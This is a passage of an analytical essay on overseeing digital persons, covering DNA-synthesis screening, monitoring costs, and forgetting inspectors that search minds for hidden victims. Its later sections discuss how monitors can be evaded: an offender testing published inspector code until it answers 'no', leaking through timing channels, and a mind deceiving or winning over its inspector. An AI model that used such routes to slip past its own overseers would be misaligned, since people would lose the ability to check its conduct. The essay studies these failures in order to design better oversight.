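Some robots, such as those in deep space, would work too far away for anyone in a data centre to supervise them. Anokhin would put several randomly chosen minds into the same body and require them to agree before the robot did anything with serious consequences.

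### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories already have a boundary of this kind. A scientist can read about viruses and design DNA sequences on a computer without anyone's approval. When the scientist orders the physical DNA, the company making it compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that a US advisory board recommended concentrating on this step in 2006. Companies began to screen orders in the late 2000s, and an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, standardised their methods.

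For most of the time since then, screening in the US was voluntary. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened, but it largely took the companies' word for it. A new policy of 5 November 2026 adds verification and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main rules:

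- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.
- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening service that the US standards agency, NIST, has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
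- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding at once and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers, but only if it has the funding.

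The rule for benchtop machines is the closest to what Anokhin has in mind, because the machine does nothing until someone outside the laboratory has approved the job. However, the rule applies only to newly made machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but does not require it (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

The policy also doesn't cover research done without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

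Estimates of screening coverage depend on whether they count orders or suppliers. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that experts think about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if the companies that screen are mostly large. Some suppliers may also screen without saying so. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully.

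The European Union is considering a law that would cover every supplier on its market, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, but the government was planning tighter controls on AI in gene-making technology by August 2026, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). China has no national policy, but some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

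Moving from a recommendation to a partly binding rule has therefore taken 20 years, even though the boundary has only a few hundred known suppliers. One reason is that a supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, so careful suppliers may lose customers to careless ones, as honest auditors did in Gujarat. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would also bind all of their competitors.

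DNA is also easier to police than most physical acts, because experts can maintain a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody could list every dangerous thing a general-purpose robot might do in a kitchen. Checks on customers would be weaker for digital persons. A supplier can learn something about a human scientist from a university address, but a digital scientist's copies could all give the same one.

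Even for DNA, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening only one safeguard among many, according to 王方. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would limit the damage from any pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

### How many digital minds there might be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the 95% confidence interval covers several orders of magnitude.

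Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it has several, but not necessarily all, of these observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to deal with its surroundings, a capacity to learn, and general intelligence. The system does not have to be conscious. Some of the digital minds he counts may therefore lack a person's moral claims, so there could be far fewer digital persons than digital minds.

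He makes the estimate in two ways. The first starts from demand. For each possible use, such as virtual friends, robot pets or replacements for office workers, he estimates when a good product will appear, how many customers it could have and how quickly they will adopt it. He then adds up the uses to get the total. This may count some minds twice, since one AI could be both a friend and a secretary to the same person, but he doubts this changes the result much.

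Shiller's second method starts from the supply of computing power. He projects the total for AI chips, assumes that a small share of it (0.01% in a moderate scenario) will run digital minds, and calculates how many minds that share could support. He concludes that there will probably be enough chips for most of the digital minds people want, so the number will depend more on whether people are comfortable with AI systems that resemble persons.

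*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, who gave a median probability of 50% that a conscious digital mind will exist by 2050. Assuming the first one is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds' total capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion humans within five years of its creation. The sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

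### One billion digital persons

If one billion digital persons each produce 100 outputs a day, the overseer has 100 billion outputs to check daily. At the earlier base rate of one in ten million, 10,000 of them are seriously harmful. The table compares reviewing all outputs with reviewing only those that cross the physical boundary, assuming those are 1% of the total. The last two rows use the selective monitor (70% detection, 0.01% false alarms) and the earlier figures of 48 minutes or $150 per alarm.

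| | Every output | Only the 1% that cross |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed a day | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| False alarms a day at a 1% rate | 1 billion | 10 million |
| False alarms a day at a 0.01% rate | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Human reviewers needed | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Cost of the alarms a year | $550 billion | $5.5 billion |

The monitor itself also takes computing power. Its overhead, as a fraction of what the digital persons use, is:

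overhead = share of outputs reviewed × (monitor's cost / person's cost)

Each cost is the expense of reviewing one output divided by the expense of producing it. If the monitor costs a tenth as much as the person, reviewing every output adds 10% to the computing bill, enough to run another 100 million persons. Reviewing only the outputs that cross the boundary adds 0.1%. If the overseer spent the full 10% there instead, it could afford a quorum of ten reviewers for each output, each as costly to run as the person under review. A narrow boundary therefore lets the overseer use much more capable monitors, provided that it can trust them.

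Encryption would lower the monitor's relative overhead further, but only by making the person more expensive to run. If it made the person 10,000 times more expensive, a monitor that read unencrypted outputs on ordinary chips would add only a tiny fraction to the total cost.

The 1% is a guess, and the true share depends on what counts as crossing the boundary. A digital person who pilots a robot may send it hundreds of commands a minute, so reviewers would have to approve whole tasks or scripts.

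Messages to humans are a bigger problem. In Shiller's median forecast, the most common digital minds are consumer companions and assistants, which would presumably produce mostly messages to humans. If those messages counted as crossing the boundary, the overseer would again have to review most of the traffic. If they did not, a digital person could get around the robot's quorum by asking a human to do the physical task.

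### What a delay costs a fast mind

Reviews also take time, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed at which it runs. For a digital person who runs 1,000 times faster than a human, waits would feel like this:

| Wait by the clock | Wait as the person experiences it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 48 minutes | 33 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days |
| 8 hours | 11 months |
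| 3 days | 8 years |

Few friendships or businesses could survive an hour's delay on every message, which is a strong reason not to have humans review ordinary conversation before it is delivered.

A delay at the physical boundary matters less, because the physical world is already slow. If a laboratory needs three days to make and deliver DNA, the fast person already waits eight subjective years, and an hour of review adds just over 1% to that wait. Live control, such as robotic surgery, cannot pause for review, so reviewers would have to approve the surgeon and the procedure beforehand and supervise the operation as it happened.

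Fast minds would also produce more outputs. If each of the billion persons lived 1,000 days in one calendar day and acted at the same rate throughout, the selective monitor's false alarms would rise from 10 million to 10 billion a day. Checking them would take a billion human reviewers, and monitoring only the boundary would still take ten million.

A limit on physical acts could prevent this. If each person may start one per calendar day, the boundary never has to handle more than a billion a day, however fast people think. But each person would then wait almost three subjective years between physical acts. The overseer could allow more by using digital reviewers who run as fast as the people they check, since a 48-minute review would then take about three seconds, but it would have to trust reviewers whom no human could keep up with.

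Politics might speed up as well. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions kept their usual frequency but happened on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan. At 1,000 times human speed, a society that had a revolution every 50 subjective years would have one every 18 calendar days. A new regime might take over or abolish the boundary, possibly before human reviewers had finished investigating a single difficult case.

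### Crimes that never reach the boundary

In a mostly digital society, many of the worst crimes would need no physical act. Someone could murder a digital person by deleting them, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital person can amount to kidnapping. They add that a group of copies might earn its living from knowledge that no one else has. A state whose wealth was mainly such knowledge could lose that wealth in a single theft.

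They also think that cyberattacks could be more tempting than conventional war. Massacring a country's human population destroys its economy, but an attacker who replaced a digital population and left the hardware intact could use the machines for their own side. Elections would be vulnerable too, since a faction could mass-produce minds that reliably supported it.

These crimes limit what a guarded boundary can achieve. If half of the 10,000 harmful outputs a day crossed it, the selective monitor would catch 3,500. If only one in 20 crossed, it would catch 350, and even a perfect monitor would miss the other 9,500.

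Anokhin accepts that virtual space has black balls of its own, such as software vulnerabilities, but considers them more manageable. In the physical world, anyone who finds a destructive use for matter and energy can use it without permission, whereas people in a virtual world get only the computing time, memory and bandwidth that the platform gives them. If something begins to spread or to use too much, the platform can slow it down, cap it, shut it off or restore backups.

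Rationing works best against harms that need a lot of computing. A program that doubled every minute would go from one copy to a billion in half an hour, but it would stop at ten if its owner had only enough memory for ten copies. Rationing works less well against an attacker who breaks into other people's accounts, because each account has its own allowance. It does nothing about hardware the platform does not control, and it does not stop blackmail, fraud or propaganda, which may take only a few hundred words.

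A backup could restore a murdered person, but without anything that had happened to them since the last save. Someone living 1,000 times faster than a human could lose 2.7 subjective years between nightly backups. To keep the loss below one subjective day, the platform would have to save each person every 86 seconds. If an attacker altered people's minds and nobody noticed for a month, restoring the last clean backup would erase 82 subjective years.

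Backups cannot undo some harms. Restoring the victim of a theft does not take the stolen copy away from the thief. A person who was tormented has still suffered, even if their restored self remembers none of it. If a demagogue persuades a million people to support him, restoring them all to backups from before he persuaded them would probably be a worse violation than anything he said.

Encrypted homes make restoration harder because Christiano's counting devices block any return to an earlier state. Someone would need the authority to allow exceptions, and they could abuse that authority to rewind people who were well.

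The boundary also depends on software that an attacker could change. Anokhin's example of an act that needs independent review is a change to a robot's control code. Changes to the code that counts a quorum's votes or allocates computing time should also need review, since anyone who could rewrite that code would no longer need approval for anything. The overseer would therefore have to restrict some purely digital acts as strictly as physical ones.

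Bostrom and Shulman would go further and allow oversight inside computers. They suggest that digital minds may need something like child protective services, and that dangerous AIs may need close surveillance during some phases of the transition to advanced AI. Anokhin does not want anyone to monitor everyday life, partly because he does not know what intelligent life should ultimately aim for and wants many kinds of minds to be free to explore.

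His alternative still gives the platform enormous power over its residents. The platform could pause a person indefinitely by cutting their computing time to zero, without reading any of their thoughts or messages. Pausing someone this way needs a quorum at least as much as moving a robot does.

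## An inspector that forgets: reading minds without exposing them

A guard at the physical boundary cannot help a victim who exists only inside the offender's mind. For such cases, Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in an inspector, a digital mind with full access to a private computer. It would examine everything there, report whether any criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone concerned could check how it worked.

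Because software can forget what it reads, an inspector program is the most serious rival to output monitoring. It would read all of a person's internals, yet nobody outside would learn anything from them except the verdict. No human could do this job. A police officer who searches a house for a gun, for example, also sees the diary on the desk and cannot choose to forget it.

### Crimes that produce no output

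The strongest reason to inspect a mind's internals is what Bostrom and Shulman call mind crime, in which a mind creates conscious beings within its own computation and abuses them. Their example of a digital actor shows why an output monitor would miss it. Like a human actor, a digital actor can play a character in agony while feeling content. But a digital "method actor" might model the character in such detail that the model itself suffered, while the actor felt fine. The performance would look the same in both cases, so a monitor that reviewed the recording would have nothing to flag.

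The actor in this example may not know that anyone is suffering. Threats of punishment would do little to prevent such accidents, so someone would have to find the victims.

Nobody knows whether digital minds will ever harm conscious beings that exist inside them, but the harm could be very large. Bostrom and Shulman think a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation, which would limit how many victims a human-sized mind could hold. But a mind that used a million times as much computing as a human-like person could fit 10,000 human-like victims into 1% of its capacity.

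### From treaty inspectors to sniffer dogs

The idea of a forgetting inspector began with arms control. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined two rival states, each governed by copies of emulated minds, that wanted a treaty against dangerous technologies. Each would need inspectors on the other's territory, but neither would want them to learn about its defences. His solution has four parts:

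1. Both states contribute copies to a joint team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering.
2. Each member has an independent way to alert the world to a violation.
3. The team's messages are public, and too short to hide a code.
4. The states regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that nobody can use what they learned to plan an attack.

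Bostrom and Shulman apply the same idea to personal privacy. They also cite Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated humans. It discusses copies that exist only long enough to do one task and report the result. An inspector of that kind would stop existing after it reported, so it could not later misuse what it had seen.

In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel (2021) reaches a similar result with encryption instead of forgetting. He compares an officer who searches a bag by hand, and so learns everything in it, with an ideal bomb-sniffing dog that reveals only whether the bag contains explosives. A program that computes on encrypted data could work like the dog. In his example, technology companies keep their users' data, and a government agency writes a program to recognise signs of a crime. An independent body checks that the program's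 false-alarm rate is below a legal maximum. The companies and the agency then run the program jointly on encrypted data. The agency receives only a list of suspects and needs a judge's approval to see more.

Developers in Estonia designed a system like this to find tax fraud by comparing companies' declared sales and purchases without exposing their records, but Estonia did not adopt it. Garfinkel considered mass surveillance of this type infeasible when he wrote, partly because programs were too inaccurate at recognising rare crimes such as terrorism. AI has improved greatly since then, but searching for rare crimes still produces many false alarms for each correct one.

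The comparison with dogs also has a legal limit. According to Garfinkel, the US Supreme Court has traditionally held that a dog's sniff is not a search if the dog reports only unlawful activity, is accurate enough and does not trespass. But in *Florida v. Jardines*, the court required a warrant before police could bring a drug-sniffing dog to the porch of a private home (Brennan Marquez and Tutt 2017). That ruling depended on physical intrusion, so a court might treat software differently. Still, inspecting a mind would be much more intrusive than bringing a dog to a porch, and the analogy seems to support inspections with a warrant better than routine checks of everyone.

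### How an inspector would recognise a victim

An inspector that only looked for thoughts about torture would flag novelists, historians and survivors. Similarly, Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in an AI system, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An inspector therefore has to identify whole propositions and determine whether the mind believes them, wants them to be true or is only supposing them.

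Chalmers calls a system that records these attitudes over time a thought logger. For a chess program, a simple log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log would have to be selective because a mind may have infinitely many beliefs. For example, anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese.

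Even a perfect log of a digital mind's beliefs and goals might not reveal mind crime, because the inspector also has to know whether a character simulated by that mind feels anything. Chalmers considers "consciousness logging" harder than thought logging. It would probably need a scientific theory of how computation gives rise to experience, and there is no agreed theory.

An overseer could avoid part of this problem by allowing people to create only those advanced digital minds whose suffering it knows how to monitor. One way to choose them relies on a thought experiment. Suppose a surgeon replaces the neurons of a person looking at a red apple, one by one, with chips that do exactly the same job, until the whole brain consists of chips. If the final brain saw green, there would be two stages along the way that differed in no more than a tenth of the brain but had very different experiences.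 By switching between them, the surgeon could make the apple look red, then green, then red again. Yet the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed, because the chips do the same job as the neurons. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss this, so the chip brain probably sees red too.

The same reasoning applies to pain. If a series of such steps could connect a digital mind to a normal human brain, the mind should suffer in the same functional states as a human. The overseer could monitor the mind for those states and keep it from entering them. Output monitoring could not do this reliably, since people can suffer without showing it.

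This policy would exclude most advanced minds that are not close models of human brains, including many that might be happier or more capable. It would also require constant access to the internals of every mind it allowed. And it might still miss mind crime, because a licensed person could imagine a being so unlike a human that the argument did not apply to it. The person's happiness would not show that the imagined being was happy too.

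### The case for leaving thoughts alone

Human rights law protects thought more strongly than conduct. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but not what they think. States may not suspend the article even in an emergency. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, added that nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts. An inspector that a person could not refuse would arguably force such a disclosure even if it revealed only one fact about the person.

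Horiuchi (2026) notes in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that the scope and legal form of freedom of thought remain contested. The covenant's drafters had only humans in mind, so legislators would have to decide whether digital persons have the same right. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of thought needs to be adapted for AIs with superhuman mental abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires.

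Absolute protection of private thought makes sense if a thought harms nobody until someone acts on it. But a mind that torments another mind inside itself has already harmed someone, so its conduct is more like abuse in a private home than a wicked fantasy. Searching a mind for victims is therefore easier to justify than searching it for criminal plans, since a person who is only thinking about a crime may never commit it.

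In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that surveillance can wrong a digital mind. They imagine Emma, an emulation based on the brain scans of thousands of people. The company that makes her constantly monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without telling her, to learn how she acts when she thinks nobody is watching. Bradley and Saad compare her to a citizen of a futuristic totalitarian state. The company might eventually shape Emma into someone who would consent to the monitoring, but they object to consent that depends on earlier deception and brainwashing.

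Emma's case is extreme because her surveillance is secret and the company also edits her mind. An inspector with public code, a known purpose and no power to change anything would avoid much of this. The inspection would still be compulsory, and an overseer that had designed the person could not rely on the person's approval to justify it.

Chalmers thinks it would be unethical to log a human's thoughts without consent. Few people believe that current AI systems have privacy rights, but he thinks a conscious and fully reflective AI might have moral status and rights similar to a human's. Society would then have to weigh the violation of its privacy against benefits such as preventing harm to humans, and he expects the right balance to be hard to find.

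Privacy is one of several conflicts between safety and welfare. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* summarises a 2025 paper in which Long, Sebo and Sims compare safety measures for AI with the treatment of people and animals. Confining an AI resembles captivity, reading its internals raises privacy concerns, and shutting it down raises questions about death. They conclude that no safety measure clearly avoids welfare concerns, although the severity of those concerns depends heavily on the context and the system.

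A private inspector could also make bad laws easier to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman mention gambling, prostitution and drug laws among the rules that might one day apply inside computers. Garfinkel warns that removing privacy as an obstacle to enforcing an unjust law would do harm. States have sometimes banned religions or sexual relationships that people could continue only in secret. Shulman accepts that the ability to assign one loyal copy to watch every other resident could protect a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

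### Whether reading outputs is gentler

Output monitoring lets a person think unobserved. They can write an angry letter, regret it and delete it before anyone else reads it. But a capable monitor may be able to infer much of what they kept to themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking" if it built a detailed and accurate model of their inner thoughts from their public behaviour.

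Current evidence of this ability is modest. Horiuchi describes a study in which the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a model that labelled someone "above average" on a trait would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But those models are now old, and an overseer could have far more data, since each digital person in the earlier example produces 36,500 outputs a year.

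Wrong guesses can do harm too. Horiuchi compares two employers who receive the same score labelling an applicant emotionally unstable, one from a wearable device that records neural signals and the other from the applicant's writing. The judgement is the same, but the law may protect the applicant only in the first case. California's definition of neural data, for example, expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. A 2025 UNESCO recommendation calls for consistent ethical principles for both types of data, but it is not binding.

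Horiuchi proposes that regulation should begin whenever technology attributes a mental state to an identifiable person, whatever data it uses. The most intrusive uses would face a presumptive ban, and neural recording could bring extra duties because it may be invasive. This suggests that an output monitor should face stricter rules if it labels a sender "hostile" based on 1,000 letters than if it blocks a payment because the recipient is on a sanctions list, since only the label attributes a mental state to the sender.

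The limit is hard to maintain when an output's harmfulness depends on intention, because a monitor that cannot consider what the sender meant will make more mistakes. The overseer could instead let the monitor infer the sender's intentions but require it to forget those inferences after each decision. The monitor would then miss patterns that develop over months, and there would be less evidence for an appeal.

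A monitor could also mistreat a digital mind itself, which is the crime it cannot detect. If it predicted a person's behaviour by simulating them in enough detail, the simulation might be conscious, and the monitor might then put it through frightening situations to see how it reacted.

Blocking outputs can also do harm. Moret (2025), as summarised by MINT Lab, argues that restricting an AI's behaviour may frustrate its desires, make it suffer and reduce its autonomy. An inspector that read all of a person's thoughts but almost never interfered could leave them freer to act than a monitor that left their thoughts private but held up their letters. Which is gentler depends on whether the person minds being observed more than being stopped.

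### How much one bit reveals

A compromise would run the inspector inside the encrypted home and release only its verdict, "yes" or "no", which is one bit of information. Two verdicts have four possible combinations, three have eight, and *k* verdicts have 2^k. However much the inspector reads, an outsider who sees only the verdicts can distinguish at most 2^k cases. Therefore:

information disclosed by k inspections ≤ k bits

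A daily inspection would disclose at most 365 bits a year, whereas a mind that filled one terabyte of memory would contain eight trillion.

The average disclosure would usually be much lower, because an outsider learns little from an answer they already expected. If the probability of a "yes" is *p*, the average information in a verdict is:

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a yes-or-no answer equals one bit only when both answers are equally likely. If one inspection in 1,000 gives a "yes", the average is about 0.011 bits per inspection, so a year of daily inspections would disclose at most about four bits on average.

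Output monitoring can easily disclose more than daily one-bit inspections. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, human reviewers would read about 3.65 of an average person's harmless outputs each year. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter. If each output were a message of 2,000 letters, the reviewers would learn about 7,300 bits a year, or 20 times the most that those inspections could disclose.

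But the number of bits is a poor measure of harm. One bit can reveal that someone belongs to a banned religion. An overseer that could choose a new question every day could also extract a dissident's list of friends letter by letter, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a million. The law would have to fix the question in advance as well as limit the number of inspections.

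The limit of *k* bits also assumes that only the verdicts get out. If the inspector could answer at any of 1,000 moments, its choice of moment could carry almost ten extra bits. Every inspection should therefore take the same time and use the same amount of memory. If the inspector crashes, the system should still give one of the two permitted answers, because an error message would be a third answer.

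A victim may exist only some of the time. Suppose a mind torments someone during 1% of its life and cannot predict when the inspector will check. One random check has a 1% chance of coinciding with the abuse, and it takes 230 checks for a 90% chance that at least one does. Reporting every result would disclose up to 230 bits, but the inspector could instead carry a single bit from one check to the next, recording whether it had found anything so far, and release it at the end of the year. But a victim found in January would have to wait until December. Monthly verdicts would shorten the wait to a month at most and disclose up to 12 bits a year.

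#### After the inspector says yes

The limit no longer protects someone once the overseer opens their home to investigate. Suppose 100 of one million homes contain victims, and the inspector detects 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 99 guilty homes and about 10,000 innocent ones, so opening every flagged home would expose the minds of about 100 innocent people for each offender found.

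A second inspector could check the reported homes before anyone opened them. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first inspector's, it would flag 98 guilty homes and 100 innocent ones. This would disclose only one more bit about each person it checked. A judge could then consider each of the 198 cases. But if both inspectors mistook the same vivid daydreams for victims, the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.

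### Who would let the inspector in

Christiano designed his encrypted homes so that nobody outside would hold a key. One way to inspect a home without an outside key is for the occupant to agree to run the inspector. The home's controller could sign the verdict to prove that the approved program had examined the occupant's real, current state and not a harmless substitute. However, occupants who were hiding victims would refuse.

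If the overseer penalised refusal, perhaps by withholding computing time, agreement would mean much less. Horiuchi observes that a right to refuse has little value when refusal brings a substantial disadvantage or leaves no equivalent alternative. For a digital person, losing computing time would be worse than almost any disadvantage a human employer or website could impose.

Alternatively, the law could require every new home to have an inspector built into its controller. Nobody would need a key or permission later. But the overseer could not improve the inspector without the occupant's agreement, even if researchers learned how to recognise a new type of victim. A mechanism for forcing updates would also let the overseer install a program that revealed everything.

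A third possibility is to split a key between several trustees. Garfinkel describes methods that divide a secret into shares, none of which reveals anything alone. The trustees can jointly compute on the divided data without reassembling it, and send the result to someone else. If there are five trustees and all must cooperate, one honest trustee can protect the person's privacy, but one uncooperative trustee can block every inspection. If any three are enough, inspections can continue without the other two, but three corrupt trustees could read the whole mind.

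Joint computation is also slow. The best methods Garfinkel found made training a neural network about 1,000 times slower. If a yearly inspection normally took as much computing as one hour of the person's life, the same overhead would raise it to 1,000 hours' worth, or about 11% of the computing needed to run the person for a year without encryption. An overseer could probably spare that much computing once a year but not every day.

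### Whether to trust the inspector's code

Publishing the code lets outsiders look for hidden channels and check that the program deletes what it has read. They also need to know that the published program is the one that ran. Garfinkel suggests using SNARKs, short proofs that a computation followed its rules, to show that an agency ran an approved program. These proofs can keep the program's details secret, which matters because an offender could run published code on their own mind and keep disguising the victim until the verdict was "no".

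Chalmers expects a sophisticated AI could find many ways to evade thought logging even without this advantage. Keeping the code secret might make evasion harder, but the public would then have to trust whoever approved it. If operators could choose the inspector, they might pick a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

A proof that the right program ran does not show that the program can recognise suffering. An overseer can test an output monitor with planted cases, but doing the same for this inspector would mean creating minds that suffer, which would itself be mind crime. Programs that only imitated suffering would not test this ability, because a good inspector should answer "no" for them. Volunteers who agreed to brief discomfort would make better tests, though the results might reveal little about how well the inspector recognises suffering in a very different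 kind of mind.

A verdict of "no" is also a strong claim, because it means there is no victim anywhere in the computation. Garfinkel makes a similar point about arms control, where proving that a country has no prohibited material is much harder than proving that it has some.

An inspector may need to be a sophisticated mind itself to recognise a victim. Publishing its code would then give much less assurance, because engineers can have every number in a neural network and still not know how it will behave. The mind under inspection might also deceive the inspector or win its sympathy. Resetting the inspector to a saved state would stop this influence from lasting, but its verdict could already be wrong.

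Such an inspector might have a person's moral claims too. If an overseer had one million digital persons inspected daily, with a fresh copy of the inspector for each inspection, it would create and delete 365 million copies a year. Shulman notes that, on some views of personal identity, replacing someone with a copy from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Bradley and Saad hold that destroying a person typically wrongs them seriously, and that the routine deletion of Emma's copies is a likely example. A simpler program with no experiences would avoid this problem, but it might not understand minds well enough to recognise a victim.
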